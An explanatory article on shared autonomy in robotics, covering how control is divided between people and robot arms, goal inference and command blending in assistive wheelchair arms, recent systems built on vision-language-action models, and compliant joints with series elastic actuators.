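# Shared autonomy in robots: dividing control between people and machines, and whether full autonomy is the right goal

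## What it means to share control of a robot

In shared autonomy, a person and a machine both influence what a robot does during a task. The term covers everything between a robot that a person steers by hand and one that does the whole job alone. Surgeons share control with robotic instruments, some wheelchair users with robotic arms mounted on their chairs, and drivers with cars that hold their own lane. Here, "robot" also includes cars and aircraft whose computers can move the controls.

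The differences between designs are easiest to see in a single small task. Suppose a person with a joystick and a video screen wants a robot arm in another building to pick up a cup of water.

### One cup, several ways to divide the work

In *teleoperation*, a person directly controls a robot arm from a distance. The gripper follows the joystick, and the software only converts the person's hand movements into joint movements. It doesn't correct mistakes, so if the person tilts the wrist while the gripper is holding a cup of water, the water spills.

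In *shared control*, the person and the machine act on the motion at the same time. The person still steers towards the cup, while the software keeps the gripper upright or slows it near the table. *Telerobotics*, a handbook chapter by Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues (2016), describes several versions. The robot may correct the person's commands, add its own movements to them, or handle one subtask, such as maintaining a grasp for a long time. That last version suits the cup well, since the person can move it while the machine grips it. Another version is the *virtual fixture*, a wall or guide rail that exists only in software and guides motion much as a ruler guides a pencil. Every such design needs *arbitration*, a rule for how much weight each side's command gets. The simplest rule is a weighted average of the two commands.

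In *traded control*, the person and the machine take turns. The person drives the arm to within a few centimetres of the cup and presses a button, the machine closes the fingers and lifts, and then the person takes control again. Each change of control is a *takeover*. The joystick stays where the person left it while the machine lifts, so an arm that copies the stick's position would jump when the two are reconnected. Niemeyer and colleagues give three remedies: moving the arm or the joystick automatically until they match, waiting for someone to align them, or reconnecting them with an offset.

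Under *supervisory control*, a person sets a goal, such as "pick up the blue cup", then watches and corrects the machine as it carries out the motions. *Remote assistance* is a form of supervisory control in which the person is less involved. The machine works until it reaches a problem it cannot resolve, such as which of two blue cups to pick up. A person elsewhere then gives the answer or suggests a course of action, while the machine controls the motion throughout.

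*Full autonomy* means that the machine does the whole task, within stated conditions, without needing a person's input while it works. An arm that reliably lifts mugs from a clear table is fully autonomous under those conditions, but it may not be with other objects or on a cluttered table. In *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Zilberstein (2015) argues that many machines sold or described as autonomous are really semi-autonomous. His example is the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which cleans alone until it gets stuck in a corner or has to climb stairs.

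### Where the terms came from

Remote manipulation began as a way to handle radioactive material. In the 1940s and 1950s, Raymond Goertz built arms that let workers do this from behind shielding, at what became Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Operators controlled the first arms with a row of on–off switches and could not feel the load, so Goertz later linked the arm the operator moved mechanically to the arm that did the work.

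Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, considered how an operator on Earth could do complicated manual work on the Moon when every signal is delayed. An operator who steers by watching a delayed picture corrects errors that are already out of date, and soon learns to move a little, stop and wait. Continuous force feedback adds to the difficulty, because the delayed force pushes on the hand that is steering and destabilises the arm. Under supervisory control, the operator avoids the problem by sending goals to a computer at the far end, which makes the fast corrections itself. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, adds that this method helps even without a delay, since a slipping object needs a quicker reaction than a distant operator can give.

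The term "shared control" followed in the early 1970s. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, traces it to work on an "autonomous control subsystem" at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Sheridan reviewed this history, which gives it some authority. *A Computer-Based Learning System for Remote Manipulator Control*, by Freedy, Hull and colleagues (1971), describes how such a subsystem learned. It recorded what the operator did in which circumstances, built up conditional probabilities, and used them to supplement the operator's commands. The idea of a machine that infers what its user is trying to do is therefore more than fifty years old. It is less clear where the work took place, because a follow-up by Freedy, Weltman and Lyman (1972), *Learning control systems using computer with application to remote manipulation*, lists a company, Perceptronics of Encino, California,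 as the affiliation.

The term "shared autonomy" entered robotics about twenty years later, and among the first projects to use it was ROTEX, a German experiment that flew on the Space Shuttle Columbia in 1993. According to *ROTEX (1988–1993)*, by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), a small six-axis arm inside a laboratory rack assembled a truss structure, connected and disconnected a replaceable unit, and caught a floating object. Communication with the ground took five to seven seconds, so operators on Earth worked with a graphical simulation that ran ahead of the real arm. The arm made fine corrections on board using sensors in its gripper, including nine laser range finders. *Sensorbased space robotics* (Hirzinger, Landzettel and Dietrich, 1993) calls this local sensing the basis for shared autonomy and reports that the simulation predicted even the corrections. Astronauts also teleoperated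 the arm from inside the spacecraft, and some tasks ran from programs written in advance, so the mission used most of the arrangements in the cup example.

Researchers have never consistently distinguished "shared control" from "shared autonomy", and some of the ROTEX group's own papers used the terms interchangeably. In *Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Selvaggio, Cognetti and colleagues (2021) proposed that in shared control a person sets the machine's share by hand, while in shared autonomy the system adjusts its own share. The distinction is useful, but it has not been widely adopted. The later survey by Hagenow and colleagues, with Selvaggio as second author, again treats the terms as synonyms. From here on, "shared autonomy" refers to the whole family, and "shared control" refers only to cases like the cup example, where person and machine act on the motion together. Older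 work often classes shared and traded control as forms of supervisory control.

### Scales of automation, and the trouble with a single number

Engineers also wanted a way to describe how much automation a system has. The best-known answer is a ten-level scale from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Here is the commonly reproduced form of the scale, applied to the choice of how to grasp the cup.

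| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of possible grasps |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it |
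| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The steps between levels differ in size. If the operator does not answer, the arm stays still at level 5 but moves at level 6. For an operator who is distracted or cut off, that step probably matters more than the next three.

The scale mostly concerns decisions, but a robot does more than decide. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Suppose one robot arm finds every cup on a table by camera and recommends a grasp, but leaves all the steering to the person. Another waits for the person to click on a cup and choose the grasp, then moves by itself. The two arms might get similar ratings on a single scale, but they fail in different ways. With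 the first, the person notices at once when the motion goes wrong, but may never learn of a cup that the camera missed. With the second, the person has specified which cup to pick up, but nobody is steering if the motion goes wrong.

Parasuraman and colleagues used the finer rating because automation changes the operator's work as well as removing some of it, and can require new coordination. They wanted designers to judge the automation of each function first by its effect on the operator's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill, and then by its reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

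A single scale also makes every gain for the machine look like a loss for the person. Software that keeps a cup level while the person steers adds automation without taking away any decision the person wanted to make. The automation levels used for cars have similar problems.

Four ratings are better than one, but neither scheme reliably predicts how operators will behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex systems, agree with the researcher David Kaber that models of this type may not describe what operators do outside constrained, artificial experiments. The ratings are best read as a description of a design, and finding out how people will behave when they use it takes trials in realistic conditions.

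### Changing the division during a task

In *variable autonomy*, the machine's share of control rises and falls as conditions change. The simplest reason to change it is that the task has entered a new phase. For example, a person is good at choosing a path across a cluttered table, but a sensor in the gripper can better judge the last two centimetres, so the machine's share can grow as the gripper nears the object.

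The machine's uncertainty can also prompt a change in how control is divided. Many recent robots run on a policy, a learned program that turns camera images into movements, and it can generate several candidate movements for the same scene. If some go to a cup's handle and others to its rim, software can measure the spread and call for a person. Hagenow and colleagues review several methods of this kind and conclude that reliable triggers still need work. Candidates can differ because the scene is unfamiliar or because there are two good ways to hold the cup, and a trigger that cannot distinguish these cases will interrupt people unnecessarily. If all the candidates contain the same mistake, the software will not call for a person. The quality of the robot's sensing is a more direct signal, and the survey cites one system that returns control to the person as the robot's vision degrades.

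In *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues (2001) treated a delayed signal between operator and robot as the same problem as an inattentive operator, because an operator who turns to a second robot in effect delays control of the first. They plotted a robot's effectiveness against how long its operator had neglected it. A teleoperated robot starts out highly effective, but its effectiveness drops almost at once. A fully autonomous robot starts lower and stays at that level, while a robot that follows waypoints stays effective until the waypoints run out. The right mode therefore depends on how much neglect to expect.

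The group sketched the curves it expected to see, with only preliminary trials to support them. The height of the flat line reflected what robots could do at the time. Full autonomy on their two small wheeled robots meant wandering and making a map. More capable software raises that line, so it makes sense to hand control to the robot after a shorter absence by the operator.

When the link fails completely, designers must decide what the machine should do while nobody answers. Zilberstein distinguishes states from which the task can still succeed, with help if needed, from dead ends. When the Mars rover Curiosity detects certain irregularities, it enters a "safe mode" and waits for engineers. But stopping can be unsafe, for example when a robot arm freezes while holding hot tea over somebody's lap. Zilberstein calls a semi-autonomous system strong if its plans account for possible human help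 and it always stays in a safe state until help comes, even when people respond late or make mistakes. This guarantee depends on a model of how people respond, and he notes that there is no complete model of human cognition on which to base one.

The last trigger for shifting control is the operator's condition. Selvaggio and colleagues describe a robot that measures its partner's muscle activity through wearable electrodes and, once it passes a threshold, helps with the movement using skills it has already learned. Other systems adapt to the user's estimated skill. *Human automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) places such measurements in a longer line of work on "adaptive automation", which includes methods for classifying an operator's functional state. Tiredness could be a reason to give the machine a larger share of control, but a tired operator also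 takes over more slowly and less well if the machine later needs help.

Whatever the trigger, a person or a machine must have the authority to act on it. In the system that Goodrich and colleagues built, only the human could change the mode, but the robot had some control within a mode. In "intelligent teleoperation", it steered away from obstacles even against the operator's joystick commands, but gave way if the operator kept pushing for long enough. They also distinguished task automation, where the operator chooses to delegate, from response automation, where the machine intervenes first for safety or efficiency. Designers have to decide whether the person or the machine prevails when they disagree, and make this clear to the operator beforehand, since there may be no time to work it out during a takeover.

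### Two views of where this leads

One view is that full autonomy is the goal and human help is a stage on the way. People supply what the machine still lacks, such as better perception, a wider range of actions or common sense, and each improvement in the machine removes a reason to keep them. On this view, human help also has drawbacks. It takes up people's attention, arrives late over a poor link, and introduces the errors of tired or distracted people. Takeovers are themselves a hazard, which a machine that didn't need them would avoid. Zilberstein starts from a similar position, recommending partial autonomy where full autonomy is not feasible. If the view is right, people should have to intervene less as machines improve, and removing them altogether should make the work safer or cheaper without creating new kinds of failure.

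The other view is that lasting human involvement is the better design, even with very capable machines. Some of what a person contributes has nothing to do with the robot's weaknesses. Only the person knows which cup they want, or whether they would now prefer tea, and many people want to do part of the job themselves. Somebody also has to answer for the result, and unforeseen events will keep occurring outside the conditions the designers stated. Selvaggio and colleagues call autonomy "a means rather than the goal", and Sheridan thought it "self-defeating" to set humans against robots at all. Supporters of this view need cases in which the machine could do the whole task alone but sharing control is still safer or better for the user, because their opponents already accept that present machines need help.

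## An assistive robot arm that guesses what its user wants

A robotic arm on a wheelchair can let someone who cannot use their own arms drink, open a drawer or pick something up from the floor. Steering it is hard because the arm moves in more ways than the user can command at once. The arm needs three directions of travel and three rotations to put its gripper anywhere within reach at any angle. Opening and closing the fingers is a seventh movement. An ordinary joystick has two axes, so the user controls two movements at a time and presses a button to switch to another pair, or mode. Picking up a cup might take one mode to bring the gripper across the table, a second to lower it and turn the wrist, a third to level it and a fourth to close the fingers. If the user loses track of the mode, a push meant to carry the cup forward may tip it over.

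Besides switching modes, a person who controls a gripper directly has to think of a movement as a series of hand positions in space. Bustamante, Quere and colleagues (2021) point out in *Toward Seamless Transitions Between Shared Control and Supervised Autonomy in Robotic Assistance* that people do not naturally think of movement this way.

Shared control can supply the movements that the user isn't commanding, such as turning the wrist while the user pushes the gripper forward. To do this, the software has to identify the object the user is reaching for. The user could pick the object on a screen, but Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, argue that inferring it from the user's movements is often faster and more natural, and lets the user easily switch to another object halfway.

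### Inferring the goal from the joystick

Suppose the arm's camera has found a cup, a bottle and a plate. The software first gives each a probability of one in three. When the user pushes the stick, the software works out how likely that push would be if the user were heading for each object, say 0.6 for the cup, 0.3 for the bottle and 0.1 for the plate. It then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each object's probability by the matching figure and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. It repeats this for every new command. The cup's probability is 60% after one push, 78% after a second identical push and 89% after a third. If the user then turns towards the bottle, the cup's probability falls again.

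The result depends on the accuracy of the likelihood figures, which require a model of how people steer. The crudest model ignores the past and favours whichever object is nearest to the gripper. Dragan and Srinivasa call this "amnesic" prediction, and compared it with a method that takes into account where the movement began. They assumed that people roughly minimise some quantity, such as the length of the path, and that the probability of a route falls exponentially as that quantity rises. So the bigger the detour a user would be taking to reach an object, the less likely they are to want it.

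Suppose the gripper has travelled 20 cm. The cup was 50 cm from the starting point and is now 45 cm away, so a user heading for it would travel 65 cm in total, a detour of 15 cm. The bottle was 70 cm away and is now 52 cm away, for a total of 72 cm and a detour of 2 cm. The nearest-object rule picks the cup. With detours measured in units of 10 cm, the detour rule gives the cup a weight of e^−1.5, or 0.22, and the bottle a weight of e^−0.2, or 0.82. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives the bottle a probability of 79%.

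Dragan and Srinivasa tested both rules on the recorded movements of eight students, who had steered an arm towards the farther of two objects. The detour rule identified the right object for much more of the movement. Always making the farther object the target put the nearest-object rule at a disadvantage, but the detour rule still did better when they allowed for that.

The model's predictions can be wrong when two objects lie in line with the starting point, because a small wobble makes the farther one look likelier. The model also assumes that people take short, direct routes, but some of the students moved one joint at a time. Joystick users who have to switch modes move in a similarly piecemeal way, so the model may fit wheelchair users worse than it fitted the students.

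### Blending two commands

Once the software has a likely goal, it can compute a movement towards it and combine that movement with the user's command. Dragan and Srinivasa described the general scheme as policy blending, and its usual form is a weighted average:

u = (1 − a) · u_human + a · u_robot

u_human is the user's command, u_robot is the machine's, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the machine's share. Suppose the user commands (1.0, 0.2), meaning fast forward and slightly to the left, while the robot commands (0.8, 0.6) because the cup is further to the left. With a = 0.4, the forward part is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, and the sideways part is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.36. The arm moves at (0.92, 0.36), which points closer to the cup than the user's command does.

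Many older forms of assistance fit this formula. A virtual fixture blends the user's command with one that stays on the guide rail. When a robot completes the grasp by itself once it is close enough, the value of a jumps from 0 to 1.

Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that a, the robot's share of control, should depend on the robot's confidence in its prediction. One simple measure of confidence is max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is the distance at which confidence falls to zero. If D is 40 cm, confidence is 0.25 at 30 cm from the goal and 0.75 at 10 cm.

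The weighted average works badly when the two commands conflict. Suppose the user sees the arm heading for the wrong cup and pulls back, commanding (−1, 0), while the robot still commands (1, 0) and its weight a has risen to 0.6. The sum is 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = +0.2, so the arm keeps creeping towards the wrong cup even though the user is holding the stick all the way back. At a = 0.5 it would stand still. Similarly, if the user steers to the right of a vase and the robot steers to the left, an equal blend sends the arm straight at it.

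Dragan and Srinivasa proved that a user can always find some command that gets a stalled arm moving, unless the robot cancels or ignores every possible input. This rules out a permanent deadlock but doesn't guarantee that the arm will move the way the user wants. In the example above, the arm moves in the wrong direction.

How much such conflicts matter depends on how often the robot is wrong. The eight students used two kinds of help. In the "timid" mode, the robot's share of control rose with its confidence but never became total, while in the "aggressive" mode the robot took full control once its confidence passed a threshold. The experimenters varied whether the target was easy or hard to reach and whether the robot's prediction was right. An average task took about 28 seconds. Wrong predictions added 30.1 seconds, and the aggressive mode added 19.4 seconds overall because it was so slow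 when the prediction was wrong. But on hard tasks with a correct prediction, every student was faster with aggressive help.

By design, the robot guessed wrong in half of the trials, far more often than a useful product could. Dragan and Srinivasa calculated that aggressive help would be faster overall if the robot were wrong less than 16% of the time. The students steered by moving their bodies in front of a tracking camera, so the exact threshold probably doesn't apply to a joystick. It should still be true that aggressive help is worthwhile only when the predictions are good.

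Students who saw the arm head for the wrong object quickly pushed against it. This resistance is evidence about the goal, so software that detects it can soften the penalty by lowering its confidence in its guess and giving control back.

### Helping before the goal is certain

A robot that waits until it is confident of the user's goal can leave the user without help for much of a movement. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, built a system for Amazon that uses an operator's joystick input and gaze to infer which item in a bin they want. With six candidate goals, the system took an average of 2.6 seconds to become 90% confident, more than half of the 4.4 seconds that a whole pick took.

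Javdani and colleagues had already proposed a way round this in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015). Earlier methods first predicted a single goal and then helped the user to reach it. The 2015 method weights every possible goal by its likelihood and seeks the movement that is best on average. The paper treats the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. Here the positions of the arm and the objects are known, but the user's goal is hidden.

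Solving such a problem exactly is intractable because the software would have to work through all the commands the user might give later and what each would reveal. Hindsight optimization is a shortcut. For each goal, the software calculates the total penalty it would incur in finishing the task after a given movement if the goal were known from then on. It averages these penalties, weighted by the probability of each goal, and picks the movement with the lowest average.

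Suppose two cups are 40 cm ahead of the gripper, one 30 cm to the left and the other 30 cm to the right, so each is 50 cm away. The user is equally likely to want either, and the robot chooses the move that leaves the shortest expected distance to the wanted cup. Moving 10 cm straight ahead leaves both cups 42.4 cm away. Moving 10 cm directly towards the left cup leaves that one 40 cm away and the other 48.2 cm away, an average of 44.1 cm. The robot therefore moves straight ahead. It can start before it knows which cup the user wants, so nobody has to choose a confidence threshold at which help begins. If the left cup's probability later rises to 90%, the expected distances for the same two moves from the same position are 42.4 cm and 40.8 cm, and the arm turns left.

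The shortcut assumes that the uncertainty is about to disappear, so the robot never moves just to find out what the user wants, such as by edging to one side to see whether the user objects. Javdani and colleagues argue that the method works well where information is easy to gather, and a user with a hand on the joystick provides it constantly.

A more doubtful assumption is that users steer towards their goal as if they were unaware of the help. In Dragan and Srinivasa's study, students' movements became less precise under aggressive assistance, which made their goals harder to predict, and some students simply followed the robot's motion.

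Even so, the method did well when Javdani's group tested it on arms that a person and a machine steered together and on robots working alongside people. Compared with methods that predict first and act afterwards, it reached goals faster and needed less input from the user. It also reduced people's idle time and collisions between people and robots.

Genua and colleagues' robot also helps from the start, but its share of control shrinks as its uncertainty about the user's goal grows. They measure this uncertainty with entropy, scaled so that it is 1 when all goals are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. When choosing a movement, the software weights staying close to the operator's command by the entropy, and approaching the likely goals by one minus the entropy. If one of six items has a probability of 90% and the others 2% each, the entropy is about 0.27, so approaching the likely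 goals gets a weight of 0.73.

Twenty people used this system and two alternatives to pick items from the bin. The average was 4.4 seconds with this system, 11.2 seconds with a method that takes over only near a goal specified in advance, and 24.7 seconds with one that weights the goals by distance. In a crowded bin, the distance-based method sometimes pulled the gripper towards a neighbouring item. The group didn't test plain teleoperation, so the experiment doesn't show how much any of the three methods improves on unassisted control.

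### Templates, and a button to change who steers

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) took a different approach with EDAN, a research wheelchair with a robotic arm. Its user gives three numbers at a time, using either a three-axis joystick or skin electrodes that pick up muscle signals. A *shared control template* sets how those numbers move the arm at each stage of a task.

Bustamante and colleagues describe the template for pouring a drink. At first the three numbers control the bottle's movement left or right, forward or back, and up or down. The software tracks the distance between the bottle and the mug, and the template moves to its next stage when that distance falls below a set value. During pouring, two of the numbers control the bottle's rotation and the third raises or lowers it. The template also limits the motion, for example by setting a maximum tilt to stop liquid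 from spilling on the table. The user never has to switch modes by hand, but still decides how fast to move and when to pour.

The template narrows the set of possible movements, and the arm follows the user within that set, so the user has no second command to fight. The arm's low-level controller also divides control by adding some give when something pushes against the arm. The weakness is that somebody has to write a template for each kind of task beforehand. The template can be short, since it is all held in a single settings file, and the group ran the pouring skill it had developed for EDAN on a quite different robot, the humanoid Rollin' Justin.

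Users may also want to stop steering for a while. DLR's *Supervised autonomy to increase ease of use* lists workload, trust in the system and commitment as factors that may affect whether they do. On EDAN, the user can press a button to have a program called the automaton finish the task, which changes shared control into supervisory control. The user can take back control at any point by pressing again.

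Such changes are usually awkward, because an autonomous planner and a shared controller represent the task differently, and the planner may need a long time to compute a plan from wherever the user stopped. The automaton avoids this by issuing the same kind of three-number command as the user. At each moment it tries out a sample of possible commands and picks the one that brings the arm closest to the next stage of the template, for example by moving the bottle nearer to the mug. The template handles commands from both in the same way, so the tilt limit applies to both. Picking the best next step without looking further ahead can easily leave a robot stuck, but the templates reduce each stage to a simple movement, which makes the arm easier both to steer and to automate.

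EDAN's user decides when to get more help, so the software doesn't have to guess. But even the extra button is a burden for someone with very limited movement.

### Adding a general-purpose robot model

Templates and lists of known objects restrict an arm to tasks that engineers have prepared. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into robot movements. Because it has learned from internet data and large collections of robot recordings, it can attempt tasks that nobody programmed. In June 2026 two groups published systems that combine a user's commands with π0.5, a VLA that the company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025. Neither group trained the model further on users' corrections.

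Song, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Assistron* that the VLA π0.5 succeeded in about 47% of its trials on RoboArena, a benchmark of real-world tasks. They argue that in many failures, the model heads for the right object but misjudges the grasp or the release by a small distance. Their system therefore lets the VLA reach for the object and asks the user for help at the moment of contact.

The user says what they want, and a vision-language-action model (VLA) starts moving the arm. A small network checks the wrist camera's images for signs that the gripper is about to touch something. If it detects contact coming and the VLA is about to open or close the gripper, the system keeps the gripper as it is and alerts the user on the screen and through the joystick. The user then steers the last part of the movement and makes the grasp, after which the VLA takes control again. The user can also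 take over at any other time by moving the joystick.

While the user is steering, the system still draws on the VLA, and it combines the two in a way that deals with the vase problem. Before seeing the user's command, the VLA assigns a probability to every possible movement. It might give high values to passing on the left and on the right, and a very low value to going straight ahead. Song and colleagues treat the joystick command as an imprecise measurement of what the user intends, and apply Bayes' rule:

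p(movement | command) ∝ p(command | movement) × p(movement)

A push to the right makes the right-hand route much more likely, while the straight route stays improbable because the VLA gave it almost no probability. A setting for how imprecise the command is assumed to be determines how much weight the user's input gets. Policy blending is a special case of this method. If the VLA's probabilities had a single bell-shaped peak, and the error in the command were bell-shaped too, the most likely movement would be a weighted average of the VLA's preferred movement and the user's command. The two methods give different results when there are several good ways to do something.

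In a test with a single task, putting a grape in a drawer, this method produced shorter paths than either a weighted average or direct control. In the main study, 17 able-bodied novices tidied a table to match a picture, in five steps that included opening the drawer and putting a pen in a cup. The VLA completed 13.7% of the steps on voice commands alone. Participants completed 91.3% with Assistron and 96.3% with the joystick alone. Assistron was also slightly slower than the joystick, at 324.5 seconds compared with 305.9. But it took less effort, since participants were steering or speaking for 56.5% of the time, or about 183 seconds, whereas with the joystick they were busy throughout. Those who were slowest with the joystick gained the most time from using Assistron.

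The system from Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, leaves the inner workings of the VLA alone and combines only its final output with the user's command. The VLA has full control until the user moves the stick. The group compared three rules for what happens then: the user's command replaces the VLA's, the two get equal weight, or the weight depends on how well they agree. For the last rule they use the angle θ between the two commands:

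a = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

In the earlier example of the reversing user, the commands (−1, 0) and (1, 0) point in opposite directions, so cos θ is −1 and a is about 0.002. The arm now follows the user almost completely, whereas a fixed share of 0.6 moved it in the opposite direction. When the commands are at right angles, a is 0.5, and when they point in nearly the same direction, a is close to 1.

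Fourteen able-bodied people tried the three rules on two simulated tasks, and thirteen of them also used a real arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. The share of successful attempts was as follows.

| Who controls the arm | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal weights | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Weights set by agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |
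| Person's command replaces the VLA's | 65.5% | 77.4% |

In simulation, equal weighting was no better than leaving the VLA out. Zhou and colleagues think this is because one of the tasks required people to keep moving in the opposite direction to the VLA, a conflict in which a fixed average fails. On the real arm, the simplest rule did best. It gave the person full control for as long as they moved the stick.

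The figures for a person alone are low partly because of the test conditions. Participants watched the real arm through a webcam, had 50 seconds per attempt, and failed if they knocked anything over. In a separate test on three other tasks, an expert teleoperating the arm from the same room succeeded every time. A wheelchair user sees the arm directly, which helps, but often has a less capable input device than the gamepad in this study.

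The VLA's score depends just as heavily on the setting, and human help made much more difference where the model was unreliable. On CALVIN, a simulated kitchen where π0.5 was already good, it completed 91.3% of the steps alone and 94.9% with occasional help from an expert. When the group moved an object 15 cm or more from its usual place in another simulation, the model's success rate fell to 22.9%, while versions with human help stayed above 93%. Physical Intelligence has since published a newer model, π0.7, and a better VLA would presumably need less correction.

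### Better results, less satisfied users

Participants in Song and colleagues' study found Assistron easier and less tiring to use than the joystick, and were more willing to use it again. But they trusted it less and rated it lower for doing what they wanted.

In a 2011 study by Kim and colleagues, people with spinal cord injuries used an assistive arm for tasks such as grasping objects, and preferred the manual mode to the autonomous one. The researchers You and Hauser had found the opposite in a simulation of a complicated movement, where people preferred to click on the goal and leave the rest to the machine. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that difficulty explains the difference, since autonomy saved a lot of time in the simulation and very little in Kim's tasks. Students in their own study similarly favoured aggressive help on hard tasks when the robot was right. On easy tasks they disagreed,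 and some chose the slightly slower timid mode because they felt more in control.

Time can't be the whole explanation. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Gopinath and colleagues with 17 participants, four of whom had spinal cord injuries, in which some people chose to keep control at the expense of performance. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that arbitration should depend on both the particular user and the robot's confidence. In *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues put more weight on how well the robot infers what the user wants. They argue that help can feel like part of the user's own action when the inference is accurate, but that poor inference leads to frustrating conflicts with the machine.

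Genua and colleagues' results fit that account. Their system had an average share of 0.68, against 0.23 for the method that took over near the goal, yet participants rated their feeling of control almost the same, at 5.65 and 5.80 out of 7. Such ratings need careful reading, because people can feel in control when they are not. Some students in Dragan and Srinivasa's study thought they were steering when the robot had taken over, because it was doing what they intended. Users like these may be happy with the robot until it predicts their intention wrongly.

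Help can also make people feel better without improving the result. In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) estimated how 30 people felt while operating a two-armed robot, using their heart signals, arm movements and video of their faces. If signs of frustration, stress, fatigue or sadness lasted a full second, one of the robot's arms took over part of the task. Compared with manual control, this increased what the group calls productive states (focused or happy) by up to 39.7%, while task performance and the participants' sense of control stayed about the same.

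Most of this evidence comes from small groups. Hagenow and colleagues counted the participants in 195 papers on shared control and shared autonomy from 2020 to 2024, a quarter of which concerned assistive robots. Forty-one of the papers had fewer than two participants, which usually meant no user study or an informal demonstration by the authors. The median among the rest was 10. A study that small can detect a large gain in speed but can't show much about why users' preferences differ. The 2026 studies are somewhat larger, but tests with able-bodied volunteers can't show how someone who depends on an arm every day would weigh effort against control. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to work with wheelchair users next.

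Zhou and colleagues did test their system with one such person, a 40-year-old man who had been quadriplegic for 20 years and was very experienced with robot arms. He steered with large joysticks and buttons, using the movement left in his shoulders. Shared control cut his times by 16.9% in simulation and 15.5% on the real arm, and he succeeded at least as often as he did alone. But on the real arm he rated all three forms of shared control as more work than teleoperation, and he ranked teleoperation first in both settings. The group suspects that his skill explains this, since he found teleoperation about half as demanding as the other participants did. He also hadn't been trained on the new system and didn't know which rule was active at any moment.

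## Robots that touch people: compliant joints and force limits

A person can influence a robot arm without a joystick by taking hold of it and pushing. This works only if the arm gives way, which engineers call *compliance*. Compliance can come from a spring in the joint or from software that imitates one. It also matters in accidents, such as when a worker reaches into the path of a moving arm.

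### Why a stiff, geared arm is dangerous

Engineers have traditionally made robot arms as stiff as possible so that the tool reaches the right place and stays there when the load changes. This stiffness makes contact with a person dangerous, and the gears and controller add to the danger.

Electric motors deliver most of their power at high speed, so most arms need gears. With a 100:1 gearbox, the rotor (the spinning part of the motor) turns 100 times for each turn of the joint. Anything that stops the arm suddenly also has to stop the rotor, and the gearing multiplies the rotor's inertia at the joint by the square of the ratio, or 10,000. A rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m², mounted directly on the joint, would add the equivalent of 0.4 g at a gripper half a metre away. Through the gearbox, it would add the equivalent of 4 kg, on top of the arm's own mass.

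A position controller pushes harder when a person's hand blocks the arm. It sets the motor's effort according to the gap between the arm's actual and planned positions, and that gap widens as the planned position moves on. With a controller that adds 50,000 N for each metre of error, a gap of 1 cm produces 500 N, roughly the weight of a 50 kg person. Many controllers also add up the error over time, so the force keeps rising while the arm stands still. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) notes that a robot without collision detection will raise its motor torque to follow its planned path.

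### A spring between the motor and the load

In *Series Elastic Actuators*, Pratt and Williamson (1995) proposed making a robot's drive softer by putting a spring between the gearbox and the load. They were designing arms for Cog, a humanoid robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). When the arm collides with something, the spring gives first and spreads the shock over a longer time, which protects both the gear teeth and whatever the arm has hit.

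The spring also serves as a force sensor. Friction in a gearbox makes it difficult to tell from the motor's current how hard the arm is pushing. But the force in a spring equals its stiffness times its stretch, so measuring the stretch gives the force. The steel spring in Pratt and Williamson's test actuator had a stiffness of 34 N·m per radian, and strain gauges on its surface measured how far it had twisted. A twist of 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, meant a torque of 3.4 N·m. To apply a particular torque, the motor turns until the spring has the right twist, which is much easier than controlling force directly through the gears.

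The price is speed, because the motor has to wind or unwind the spring whenever the force changes. If the load stays still, Pratt and Williamson's equations give

F_motor = F_load × (1 − f²/f₀²)

Here f is the frequency at which the force has to rise and fall, and f₀ is the natural frequency of the motor on its spring, about 7 Hz in their test actuator. At three times that frequency, around 20 Hz, the bracket equals −8, so the motor must produce eight times the force that reaches the load. For slow changes, the spring reduces the effort the motor needs. Pratt and Williamson thought this was a good trade-off for "natural tasks", in which a limb behaves much like a spring or a damper. For tasks where it isn't, they suggested joining a slow, strong actuator to a fast, weak one, like the woofer and tweeter in a loudspeaker.

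The spring also reduces precision. A 0.7 kg weight held half a metre from the joint would twist the test actuator's spring by 0.1 radians and lower the gripper by 5 cm. The motor can turn further to compensate, but if the weight slips off, the gripper jumps up before the motor can respond. A very light load may also vibrate on the spring.

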